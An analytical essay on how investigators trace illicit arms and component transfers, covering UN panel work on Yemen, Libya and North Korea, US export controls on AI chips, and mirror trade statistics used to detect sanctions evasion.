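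The panel traced the Quds-1, the cruise missile used at Khurais, more indirectly. Its turbojet was an unlicensed copy of the TJ-100, an engine made by the Czech company PBS Velká Bíteš. But the panel found four original PBS parts among the debris, which it believed came from two of the missiles that had crashed near Abqaiq. It used the parts' serial numbers to identify the three complete engines they had once belonged to, built in August and October 2010. PBS had exported all three to China Feixiang Aviation Science Technology in Hong Kong, which bought 75 engines in total.

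PBS has sold this engine to many countries, yet all three went to the same customer. Someone probably took apart engines from the Hong Kong consignment and used some of the parts to complete the copies, one of which had a manufacturing date of April 2019. The panel asked China who had owned the engines after 2011 but had not received an answer when it reported.

Both traces depended on serial numbers. The delta-winged drones from the Abqaiq attack also contained commercial parts marked only with batch numbers, and for those the panel could name only buyers of matching stock.

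| Item | Identifier | Last recorded holder or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| German engines in Samad drones | Serial numbers | Tafe Gostar Atlas, Tehran, 2015 |
| Czech parts in Quds-1 missiles | Serial numbers | China Feixiang, Hong Kong, 2010 and 2011 |
| Swedish ignition coils | Batch number (180 units) | Excell Agency, at a flat in Pune, India, 2016 |
| Italian fuel pressure regulators | Batch number (100 units) | Glencoe Ltd, Staines, England, 2018 |
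| Irish carburettors | Batch number (500 units) | Resellers across Europe and the United States |

Goods seized in transit can be easier to trace than debris because they may still have their paperwork. In January 2019 the coalition seized almost three tons of drone parts in Jawf, in northern Yemen. The panel established from a shipping label that Guangzhou Nanyi Trade had sent them by truck to Hong Kong and then by air through Bangkok to Muscat, where someone collected them on 2 December 2018 (the main text of the panel's report has 2019, which can't be right). The consignee was an entity called Bahjat Alleqa'a, and Oman did not answer the panel's request to identify it.

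In another case, the authorities in Abu Dhabi stopped 60 Japanese servo actuators, small motors that can move a drone's control surfaces. The actuators never reached Yemen, but the commercial invoice let the panel trace them to a buyer in Sana'a, the Houthi-held capital. The panel had not found this model in the debris of any Houthi drone, and could only presume that the buyer wanted the actuators for drones or explosive boats.

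Buyers have also changed their sources. Citing intelligence reports, McElroy describes a shift from German engines to Chinese ones, which smugglers sent from Xiamen to Yemen through Mombasa in Kenya and then Salalah in Oman. More recently, Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* reports a discovery suggesting that the Houthis may be trying to adopt hydrogen fuel. After each change, investigators have no earlier examples to compare with the new parts.

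### Weapon sights that Iran said it still had

An investigator who finds a complete military weapon can often use a shorter method. Governments buy most such weapons, and manufacturers usually know which government received a given serial number or lot. If the weapon turns up elsewhere, that government is the obvious place to start.

The clearest example from the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen is a consignment that coalition forces seized in Aden on 10 December 2018. According to the UAE, it contained 178 automatic rifles, 48 rocket-propelled grenade launchers and 45 optical sights for such launchers. The panel inspected a sample in Abu Dhabi and recorded the serial numbers of 25 sights. The numbers matched kits that a Belarusian producer had exported in 2016 to Paya Pardaz Asia, a company in Tehran. The sale's end-user certificate, which identifies the final user of exported arms, named Iran's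 defence ministry.

Such certificates often include a promise not to re-export the goods without the supplier's consent. The panel did not say whether this one did, but it was valuable either way. It let the panel ask the Iranian government what had become of specific sights that were supposed to be in its possession. Without the certificate, the trace would have ended at a company in Tehran, as the trace of the German engines did, and that company could have sold the sights to anybody. The German engines had no comparable document, and the panel noted that such components do not count as arms or even as dual-use goods.

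Iran replied that it had distributed the sights with these serial numbers to various military units, which were still using them. That can't be true of the sights the panel had examined in Abu Dhabi. A producer might have used the same numbers twice, or someone might have copied them, but it seems more likely that the Iranian records were wrong or the reply was false. The reply did confirm that Iran had received the sights, which makes it hard to argue that the importer sold them before delivery. The panel wrote that the transfer "may constitute a violation" and kept investigating, partly because it did not know whether the consignment was meant for the Houthis or for a terrorist group such as Al-Qaida.

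The panel also thought the grenade launchers resembled Iranian ones. Iran replied that they looked more like products of the "Eastern Bloc". The panel's lists of markings give a reason to doubt this. Of the 23 launchers it inspected, 21 had four-digit numbers between 3295 and 4540. Someone had engraved a second number on each sight, and these ran from 3270 to 4818. No number appears on both a launcher and a sight, so they weren't matched pairs, but the overlapping ranges would make sense if the same army had numbered both. This evidence is only suggestive, since four-digit numbers are common.

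China's replies were hard to use for a different reason. In August 2018 the US Navy seized 2,522 Chinese-pattern assault rifles from a small boat off Yemen. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen thought they came from one production run, although their serial numbers spanned about 90,000. When it asked about their history, China answered that "Chinese enterprises never sold them to Yemen". That may well be true, but the panel wanted to know who had bought them. China also told the panel that it had exported no C-802 anti-ship missiles to Yemen. The Yemeni government confirmed that it had such missiles before the embargo, so either China or Yemen was mistaken, or Yemen had got them from somebody else. The panel inferred that the Houthis had taken over the existing stock in 2015, in which case there was no later transfer to find.

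The sights and the drones support different conclusions. Investigators can compare drones without an answer from any manufacturer or government, and can test the result again whenever another drone is recovered. But the comparison can show only that weapons share a producer or supplier. To name it, investigators need an item of known origin. From the sights, the panel got a year, a named ministry and 25 numbered objects that the ministry had to account for. The sights are therefore stronger evidence that something left Iran's military stocks, but they are weaker evidence of a policy, because a single corrupt officer could sell 45 sights, while it is harder to imagine one supplying numbered batches of newly built drones.

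### Weapons and vehicles in Libya

The UN has had an arms embargo on Libya since 2011. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2019) named Jordan, Turkey and the UAE as suppliers to the two sides in the civil war, and reported that they made little effort to disguise the source. The panel therefore had less need to find a hidden seller than to document how particular items had arrived.

It did this in detail for a former Irish navy ship. According to Africanews' *UN discovers Libya's violating UN arms embargo* (2019), the Irish government sold the ship to a Dutch company in March 2017 for 110,000 euros (about $122,000). An Emirati firm then bought it for $525,000 and registered it in Panama as a "pleasure yacht". The forces of Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controlled eastern Libya, paid $1.5 million for it. They armed it in Benghazi with a 40-millimetre cannon and two 20-millimetre cannons,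 much as the Irish navy had.

The Irish state was the first seller in this chain, but the suspicious sales came later. The final price was about twelve times what Ireland had received, and such a large markup for a yacht suggests that somebody was charging for risk or military usefulness. The declared destination is stronger evidence. The ship was supposed to go to Alexandria, but the panel found that it reached Benghazi without docking there. Like the certificate for the sights, the declaration gave investigators a specific claim that they could check and prove false, although it did not bind a government to anything.

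The panel used elimination to work out who had supplied the missiles used in air strikes in 2019. Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report* reports that nobody had previously identified this weapon system in Libya. A new type of weapon has probably arrived recently, whereas older weapons, like Yemen's C-802s, can predate an embargo. The panel was "almost certain" that neither the manufacturer nor China had supplied the missiles directly. That left another country that had bought them and passed them on, and the UAE was a key supporter of Haftar.

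This inference is weaker than the one about the Belarusian sights. The panel wrote to China for information that could help identify the supplier. If China named the buyer of these particular missiles, the panel would have a documented first owner to question. Until then, knowing which countries use this type of missile only narrows the list of suspects, and each can deny the missiles were its own.

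Transfers to Libya have continued. Dispatch Risk's *Libya* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 the panel confirmed that a shipment of vehicles from the UAE had violated the embargo. The cargo ship *Aya 1* had carried 240 pickup trucks, 86 of them armoured. The panel attributed the shipment to a network led by Ahmed Alushibe, a businessman with links to the authorities in eastern Libya.

*UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026) summarises the panel's latest findings, which cover October 2024 to February 2026. The panel found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach of the embargo and held three people, including Alushibe, responsible for violations. The UAE is not among the five states, even though the vehicles came from there. The panel seems to have blamed the trader for that shipment rather than the country he sent it from.

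## Why traces stop at brokers and distributors

The traces of North Korean and Houthi weapons mostly ended at trading companies, in places including Taiwan, Beijing, Tehran and Pune, which seems to be the usual pattern. In its 2025 study with Hayes, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) reports that diversion typically happens some way down the supply chain, often at the distributor. A manufacturer generally knows whom it sold to and has some reason to disclose it. With each further sale, the records tend to get worse and the seller has less reason to answer a trace request.

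### What each seller can look up

Consider an electronic part that goes from its manufacturer to an authorised distributor, then to a reseller, a broker and an unknown buyer.

The manufacturer has an invoice and a shipping record for its sale to the distributor. If the part has a serial number, the record may show who received that unit. Otherwise the manufacturer can at best look up who bought from the batch. Manufacturers often keep these records for a long time. For comparison, American export regulations require five years. The British maker of the Unha-3's pressure transmitters could still find a sale from 2006 after the launch in December 2012, and the Czech maker of the turbojets could find exports from 2010 after an attack in 2019.

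A UN panel or a private investigator can't force a manufacturer to answer, but the manufacturer has a reputation to protect, and its own government might start asking questions. CAR also offers discretion. When it published its findings on the Kharkiv missile, it didn't name the companies that made the parts because it was working with industry to trace the parts, according to Reuters' *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks* (2024).

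An authorised distributor records its sales by part number and quantity, and may not record which batch each customer received. The manufacturer can press it for an answer by threatening to end its contract. This is probably the strongest pressure anyone in the supply chain can apply, but it doesn't work on the distributor's customers. Distributors also typically lack information that would expose an illicit purchase, Hayes writes, though manufacturers often have it.

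A reseller that buys from a distributor has no contract with the manufacturer. It keeps its own invoices for as long as local tax or company law requires. The distributor can refuse to supply it again, but the reseller can buy common parts elsewhere. Customs officers or police in the reseller's own country can demand its books if they want to.

A broker may arrange a sale without handling the goods, so its paperwork might be a commission invoice that doesn't identify the parts. A broker that knows its buyer works for a sanctioned weapons programme would incriminate itself by answering a tracer's questions truthfully. Most intermediaries have less to hide. CAR found that they usually have no direct link with the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities and are simply trying to make a profit. But they may never have asked who the buyer was.

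Even a record that names an end user may be of little use. CAR's trade map for the later North Korean missiles shows three Chinese wholesalers as the "listed end user" of the European components. Wholesalers resell what they buy, so the exporter still didn't know who would use the components.

### Causes of failure

Thorough customer checks cost money, and Hayes notes that they don't appeal to companies that sell small quantities of low-value components to many buyers. The same is true of detailed records. He gives the example of a British control on aircraft parts that applies only to Iran. Many British companies that don't trade with Iran treat these parts as uncontrolled, because recording their status would cost money and bring no benefit. A foreign customer can then re-export the parts to Iran and plausibly claim it didn't know about the control.

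Investigators can partly avoid this problem by choosing the right part to trace. Katsu Furukawa, a former member of the UN panel on North Korea, told Reuters that most of the Kharkiv components in CAR's photograph looked like widely available commercial items. Past investigations had usually found a few items, such as pressure transmitters and flight control computers, that allowed the panel to track procurement routes. Few vendors sell such parts, so the paper trail should be better.

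A batch number can identify a component's buyer nearly as well as a serial number if the whole batch went to one customer, but it is of little help if the batch went to hundreds. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese component in a Shahed 136 drone in Ukraine. The manufacturer confirmed that it was the same model as one the UN panel on Yemen had seen in the delta-winged drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, CAR then linked the weapons from both wars to one buyer, because the components came from the same production batch, sent in 2017 to a company in Hong Kong, with a Chinese electronics firm as the purported end user. The Irish carburettors in the same delta-winged drones came from a batch of 500 that had gone to resellers across Europe and the United States, and the trace went no further.

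A factory that has ordered too many chips often sells the surplus to a broker. The manufacturer's records then end at the factory, a genuine customer that had a real use for the chips. The factory can say, perhaps correctly, that it used most of them and sold the rest in a mixed lot. Parts from many such lots are mixed together in places like the Beijing electronics market where the trace of the 2016 pressure transmitters ended.

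**Companies that dissolve.** If a company consists of a registration and a bank account, its owner can abandon it after a few shipments. The supplier's invoice will still name the company, but there may be nobody left to answer a trace request about what happened next. In Hong Kong, a company doesn't need a physical office, and its ultimate owner doesn't need to live there, which CAR gives as one reason the city attracts businesses engaged in proliferation.

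**Confidentiality.** Customer lists are commercially valuable, and contracts may forbid sellers from disclosing them. Sellers share some of this information with CAR because it promises discretion, but outsiders then can't check the result or connect it with their own findings. The three Chinese wholesalers are still anonymous, so another investigator who came across one would not recognize it.

**Governments often do not reply.** When sellers won't answer voluntarily, only a government can make them, so one government that doesn't reply can end every trace that runs through its territory. The Yemen panel got no reply to most of its letters. Buyers can also move their purchases to places where the government doesn't answer. KB Navis, which makes a satellite-navigation unit for several Russian missiles, stopped buying in Europe immediately after February 2022 and bought far more from a company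 in China. CAR learned this from commercially available trade records, which can sometimes provide information that sellers and governments won't.

### How many traces succeed

CAR documented well over 12,000 components from hundreds of weapons in Ukraine after February 2022. It made about 1,500 trace requests, or about one for every eight components, although a single request may cover several parts. These figures don't show what share of the requests succeeded.

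CAR's figures for 2015 to 2019 are more useful here, although they mostly cover guns and ammunition. Even if every reply in those years had contained enough to continue the trace, only about 320 would have led to a request to someone further along the supply chain, or roughly one for every ten requests sent. Some of the other traces needed no further step, because the first buyer of a rifle is often the army that lost it. The first buyer of a microchip is usually a distributor, so the trace has to continue from there.

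CAR reports that many of the traces in Ukraine, spanning hundreds of component supply chains and different manufacturers, ended at a handful of large distributors.

The chance of completing a trace can fall quickly as a part passes through more sellers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a part passed through four sellers, and that each can name the next buyer with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all four can do so is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The table gives the chance for different numbers of sellers and different quality of records.

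| Chance that each seller can name the next buyer | 2 sellers | 4 sellers | 6 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

With four sellers, raising each one's chance of naming its buyer from 0.7 to 0.9 helps more than halving the number of sellers. But real sellers aren't equally likely to answer. If they were, more traces would stop at the manufacturer than at any later seller, since every trace passes through it. Suppose the manufacturer can name its buyer with probability 0.95, the distributor with 0.85, the reseller with 0.6 and the broker with 0.2. Only about 10 per cent of traces reach the end, and about 70 per cent stop at the reseller or the broker. Better record-keeping by manufacturers is the easiest improvement to ask for, but in this example even perfect records would add only half a percentage point. Doubling the broker's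 chance to 0.4 would double the number of successful traces.

The model also assumes that each answer identifies one buyer. If each of the four sellers has only batch records and can narrow the next buyer down to three candidates, investigators have 81 possible routes.

Investigators can compensate by tracing many parts. If each trace has a 24 per cent chance of succeeding and the traces are independent, ten of them give a 94 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But traces that all run through the same distributor aren't independent, because it may refuse every request. The convergence that CAR describes therefore helps investigators if the distributor cooperates, but badly hurts their chances if it doesn't.

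Incomplete answers can also be useful in combination. CAR compares the replies from different manufacturers to look for companies they share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three manufacturers each list 100 possible buyers from a market of 5,000 companies. If the lists were random, about two companies would appear on any two lists, and the expected number on all three would be 0.04. A company on all three is a good lead, but the lists aren't random, and a very large distributor would be on all three anyway. The convergence on a few large distributors is therefore better evidence of where checks would be most effective than of who was complicit.

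### AI servers

A server with eight AI accelerators typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Far fewer companies buy them than buy voltage converters, and the maker will normally record each machine's serial number and customer, if only to honour the warranty. Most of the causes of failure above are therefore much weaker for these servers. If the chip designer, the server maker and a distributor each have a 95 per cent chance of being able to name the next buyer (another invented number), a trace gets past all three 86 per cent of the time.

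The trace may then reach a front company set up to pass the servers on. If that company has only a one in ten chance of naming its customer, the overall chance of tracing the servers past it falls to about 9 per cent. Precise records earlier in the chain can't prevent this, because they correctly show a real sale to the front company.

Still, investigators are in a better position than they were with the Chinese wholesalers. A wholesaler can say it sold a chip in good faith and forgot about it, but a company that bought 500 numbered servers for its own data centre should be able to show them to an inspector. The trace has not identified the final user, but it has produced a specific claim that someone can check, like the end-user certificate for the Belarusian sights.

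Invoices can also point to the wrong country. In the third quarter of 2024, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while products shipped there accounted for less than 1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. An investigator who followed only the invoices would look in Singapore for servers that mostly never went there. Billing in one country and shipping to another is normal commercial practice and not in itself a sign of diversion, but it means that investigators have to follow both the invoice and the shipping record.

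Governments don't necessarily know who imports or uses AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and has not required data centres to disclose their end users. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked the United States for a list of buyers.

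Johari had earlier said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that his officials would check shipping manifests with customs and wanted Washington to tell them which companies intended to bring chips in. Singapore similarly complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from American authorities during a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, a data-centre firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Sada El-Balad's *رئيس وزراء سنغافورة* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the chips' final destinations were hard to verify.

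The American exporter's files show who bought the chips, and Malaysian customs files should show whether they were re-exported. A trace needs both, but each government has been waiting for the other. Johari said Malaysia did not initially investigate Megaspeed's local subsidiary because there was no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. Both governments say they want to cooperate, so the problem looks, at least in part, more like poor organisation than unwillingness.

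### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, released a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It took effect three days later. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A&O Shearman notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

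Officials decide applications case by case. They consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it works with the Bureau of Industry and Security on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). The last criterion gives governments a reason to answer trace requests. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. UN panels have had no comparable incentives or penalties.

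The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters using this exemption must file monthly reports. According to National Law Review, the reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so the government will receive something like a batch record even though the goods have unit records. It could ask the exporter for the serial numbers later.

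A more basic weakness is that the exception for American-owned companies also gives smugglers an incentive to set up a front company with an American parent. Hayes describes how they commonly do something similar by setting up a front company inside a group of countries that trade freely with one another, such as those in Europe. The monthly report would at least name the American parent, which American investigators could then question directly.

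Another part of the rule extends the chain beyond the owner of the chips to a data centre's customers. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the export rules use. An H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers. Exporters are expected to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If it won't provide enough, the exporter must resolve that red flag before proceeding, according to A&O Shearman. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule more strictly and says that the exporter will be presumed to know of a prohibited use. On either reading, a data centre that withholds the information may lose the sale, whereas by the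 time a trace request arrives it already has the chips.

### Objections from states and companies

Singapore's main concern is the effect on its own companies and data centres. The Business Times quotes Wong as saying "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries". He also offered to facilitate American checks. In The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*, he says Singapore knows exactly how the chips in its data centres are deployed. If so, the requirement covers a small, well-monitored stock to catch goods that are only invoiced in Singapore. Those goods are the harder problem, and knowing how the local chips are deployed does not help locate them.

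Malaysia says it will comply. Its second finance minister played down the economic effect and said that Western companies dominate the country's largest data centres, many of which could presumably use the exception. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The burden would fall mainly on local operators, who need a licence for chips that American competitors in Malaysia can import without one.

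Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it disrupted supply chains. The objection to jurisdiction has some merit, since the rule governs transfers between foreign companies inside foreign countries. The American answer is that the restrictions apply to the technology wherever it goes, and that buyers accept them when they buy the chips.

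Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises the industry, describes a significant new compliance burden along the whole supply chain. It also notes the Bureau's statement that an existing control already covered some purchases on behalf of Chinese companies, as well as data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user. The Bureau advises firms that read the control more narrowly to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster, another such law firm, calls the claims in the rule about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". A company that fears prosecution for an old contract has good reason not to volunteer its records, which could make tracing harder in the short run.

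Data-centre operators may also be unable to answer a trace request. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says that most Malaysian operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some only rent out space and power, and have limited knowledge of who uses the computers inside. Tan suggests a confidential channel for reporting to the authorities. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many US-controlled chips they import, and its digital ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

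## How mirror trade statistics expose transshipment

Investigators can look for diversion without seeing sellers' records, because most countries publish import and export figures. Mirror statistics compare one country's reported exports to a second country with the second country's reported imports from the first. Investigators can run this comparison for thousands of products at once to find which products, routes and years deserve a closer look, but it can't identify a smuggler or a single shipment.

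Customs authorities classify goods by HS code, a number in the international Harmonized System. The first six digits have the same meaning everywhere, so 610510 is men's cotton shirts in every country's figures and 610520 is men's shirts of man-made fibres. Countries can add digits of their own (China uses eight), but comparisons between countries have to stop at six. For one code and one period, the gap between exporter A and importer B is

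$$\text{gap} = M - X$$

where M is the imports from A that B reports and X is the exports to B that A reports. A negative gap means that, on paper, more left A for B than arrived. Economists often use the ratio M/X or its logarithm instead, because a gap of $1 million is large for a product with $2 million of trade and trivial for one with $1 billion.

### Why the gap is rarely zero

Gaps also appear when traders are honest and customs officers are careful. Export figures give the value of goods as they are loaded, while import figures also include insurance and freight. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, note that customs services tend to monitor imports more carefully than exports because they collect tax on imports. For both reasons, the importer's figure is normally a little higher than the exporter's.

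Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are also recorded in different years. This distorts annual figures less than monthly ones, since it only affects shipments around the new year. Two customs services may also put the same machine under different codes, creating a shortfall under one code and a surplus under the other. Adding up the codes for similar products removes this error. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan publish no detailed import data, and Chupilkin and colleagues had to leave out Austria, France and Malta when they compared exports with imports, because those countries' data had large gaps.

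The biggest errors can come from goods that pass through a third place. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, faced this problem with Hong Kong's trade with China in 1998. Chinese customs were supposed to record an American machine shipped through Hong Kong as an import from the United States, but they couldn't always tell where goods had come from. Taiwan did not allow its firms to trade directly with China, so Taiwanese exporters often gave Hong Kong as the destination, and someone might change the shipping labels on the way. In the sample, the goods passing through Hong Kong were worth more than five times Hong Kong's own exports to China. If Chinese customs had wrongly attributed just a twentieth of them to Hong Kong, the error would have equalled more than a quarter of those exports.

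The size of a single gap is therefore weak evidence of transshipment. But freight costs and customs habits usually change slowly, so a gap that opens suddenly when a control begins is much stronger evidence.

### What diversion looks like in the figures

Diversion can show up in trade statistics in two ways. One country may record exports that the destination country never records as imports, because someone sold the goods on the way. Or the goods may pass through a third country, the hub, whose imports and onward exports of the same product jump together after the export control begins.

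Suppose a country bans exports of a machine to one destination, and freight and insurance to the hub add 5 per cent to the machine's value. All figures here are invented.

| Reported trade in the machine, $ million | Year before the ban | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter's exports to the destination | 100 | 10 |
| Exporter's exports to the hub | 20 | 80 |
| Hub's imports from the exporter | 21 | 52.5 |
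| Hub's exports to the destination | 2 | 27.2 |

Investigators remove freight by dividing the hub's import figure by 1.05. This gives $20 million for the year before the ban, which matches the exporter's figure. It gives $50 million for the year after, so $30 million of machines left for the hub and never arrived. Without the correction, the shortfall would look like $27.5 million. The difference is small here, but freight on heavy, cheap goods could hide a shortfall entirely.

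The hub's exports to the destination rose by $25.2 million. This figure includes freight to the hub (5 per cent) and the hub trader's profit (say 20 per cent), so investigators divide it by 1.05 × 1.2. At the exporter's prices, the hub sent on an extra $20 million of machines.

The exporter's sales to the hub rose by $60 million. Of this, $30 million was never recorded as arriving there, and $20 million went on to the destination. The remaining $10 million seems to have stayed in the hub. Buyers there may have wanted the machines for their own use, or traders may be holding them in stock or may have re-exported them without declaring it. If all the missing machines reached the destination, diversion replaced $50 million of the $90 million in lost direct sales, but the statistics don't show where those machines went.

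### "Missing imports" in China

Economists used to treat mirror gaps mostly as measurement error, but Fisman and Wei used them to study tax evasion. They reasoned that smuggling and false declarations should be more common for heavily taxed products, while there is no particular reason to expect larger freight or timing errors for those products.

They compared Hong Kong's reported exports with China's reported imports for 1,663 products, along with the Chinese import duty and value-added tax on each. They measured evasion by how far reported exports exceeded reported imports. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 per cent more evasion. On that estimate, a product taxed at a rate ten points higher would have a ratio of reported exports to reported imports about a third higher.

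In 1996, the highest and lowest Chinese tax rates within a group of similar furniture products differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between reported exports and imports was 64 per cent higher for the products with the highest rates. When the government introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, the 64 per cent difference shrank to about 3 per cent.

Fisman and Wei also worked out how importers were cheating. They compared quantities as well as values, because an importer who declares the right number of goods at a false price creates a gap only in the values. They found limited evidence of false prices and strong evidence that importers declared highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower tax rates. Once they allowed for this relabelling, they found no sign that importers under-reported total quantities.

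Relabelling to evade an export ban can be harder to detect than relabelling to evade tax. A Chinese importer evading tax had reason to lie only to Chinese customs, so the two countries' figures disagreed. A seller evading an export ban has to lie to its own country's customs service, and if its customer uses the same false code on arrival, the figures match.

### Trade with Russia's neighbours after 2022

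Chupilkin and colleagues applied the method to the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They focused on exports from the European Union and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from them to Russia with few checks. Goods travelling overland from Europe to these countries can also cross Russia.

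European exports to Russia more than halved. In March to December of 2022 and 2023, average exports to Kyrgyzstan were 5.7 times their 2017–21 level, adjusted for inflation, and exports to Armenia and Kazakhstan also rose. The extra growth in sanctioned goods was visible from April 2022, within weeks of the first large sanctions packages.

Much of this trade never reached the three countries. From 2017 to 2021, their recorded imports of a typical product were close to the exports that European countries recorded. The ratio of imports to exports fell sharply in 2022, and more than $2 billion of exported goods were missing from the import records in each of 2022 and 2023. For one category of vehicle parts, the imports recorded by Armenia and Kyrgyzstan fell from between 89 and 110 per cent of Europe's recorded exports to 30 per cent in 2022. For a category of engine parts, the ratio fell from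 95 per cent to 17 per cent in a year.

The table gives the average fall in the ratio in 2022 and 2023, relative to European trade with the rest of the world. (The paper reports changes in logarithms, which overstate large falls and understate large rises if one reads them as percentages. The percentages here are converted.)

| Type of goods | Fall in recorded imports relative to recorded exports |
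|---|---|
| Industrial goods under sanctions | 57% |
| Dual-use goods under sanctions | 49% |
| Luxury goods under sanctions | 49% |
| Goods not under sanctions | 38% |

Sanctions evasion alone does not easily explain the last row, because nobody needed to hide goods that were legal to sell to Russia. The likely explanation is that many companies stopped selling there voluntarily. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, counted 104 Western trademarks whose owners had announced a complete withdrawal. Russian buyers of those brands needed an indirect route whether or not the product was under sanctions. So not all of the missing trade was illegal, and the difference between sanctioned and other goods is better evidence of evasion than the total.

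Several checks support the conclusion that the goods stayed in Russia. The ratio had no downward trend before 2022. It fell by only about 7 per cent for other neutral countries bordering Russia or the customs union, where border officials record whether goods have left. It did not fall significantly for India, which trades heavily with both Europe and Russia but has no land border with the customs union. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and missing trade in these goods then shrank relative to missing trade in unsanctioned goods. A transit ban would be unlikely to have this effect if the missing trade were a bookkeeping error.

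The increase in exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries made up for less than a tenth of the fall in direct European exports to Russia, and 50 to 60 per cent of the rerouted trade seems to have disappeared in transit. Russia replaced more of its imports by buying from China and Turkey. For more than 450 products, though, the extra exports to the three countries exceeded half of the lost direct sales, and for laptops they exceeded the entire loss. According to bne IntelliNews, a later report found that Central Asian exports to Russia of some goods on the West's priority list (the subject of the next section) rose again in 2025.

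### North Korea, where only one side publishes

North Korea publishes no trade figures, so the UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions on it used its trading partners' figures. For its March 2022 report, the panel took data for January to September 2021 from Trade Map, a database of the International Trade Centre, and compared the commodity codes with its list of restricted goods. It then asked 46 countries to explain what they had recorded.

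Their figures added up to $157 million in exports to North Korea and $48 million in imports from it. China accounted for 97 per cent of the exports. The total had fallen by two thirds in a year, which fits the closure of North Korea's borders during the pandemic.

Many of the smaller entries turned out to be mistakes. North Korea's country code is KP and South Korea's is KR, and about a dozen governments blamed confusion between the two or similar errors in declarations. Britain had recorded $1.5 million of imports from North Korea, almost all machinery, but told the panel that all of this trade was really with South Korea. The panel's table shows no reply from 17 of the 46 countries.

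With North Korea's own export figures, investigators could have caught many of these errors themselves, because the figures would have shown no matching machinery. They could in principle look for the machinery in South Korea's exports to Britain instead, but $1.5 million would be too small to stand out from the ordinary discrepancies in a trade that large. The panel therefore had to rely on explanations from the governments it was checking.

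Other disputes were about the law rather than the data. China, which had recorded $11.4 million of ferroalloy imports from North Korea, replied that the Security Council had banned iron and iron ore without naming the HS chapter that contains ferroalloys. The resolutions did list HS codes for the metals that countries may not sell to North Korea, but not for those they may not buy from it.

Partner data also miss anything that traders don't declare. In the panel's table, China's restricted imports from North Korea include silk and ferroalloys but no coal. Yet the panel judged from other evidence, including images of the ships, that a Chinese ship had taken on North Korean coal in Chinese waters and delivered it to the port of Qinzhou by 23 March 2021. China said its investigation was continuing.

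### Genuine demand in the hub

A rise in a hub's imports may just reflect growing local demand. Malaysia's imports of AI chips are hard to interpret for this reason, because the country is building data centres. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that the surge in exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus was too large to be meant for local buyers, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial.

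A nearly sixfold rise in exports to a small economy is fairly good evidence of transshipment, but the rise of about half in exports to Kazakhstan is weaker evidence. A Kazakh company that used to buy German machines from a dealer in Moscow might now buy them directly from Germany, which would raise recorded exports to Kazakhstan without any more machines entering Russia. Transshipment can also create real demand in the hub, since its traders and hauliers spend what they earn. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the additional trade from advanced economies through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan was worth 8 to 11 per cent of those countries' GDP in 2022.

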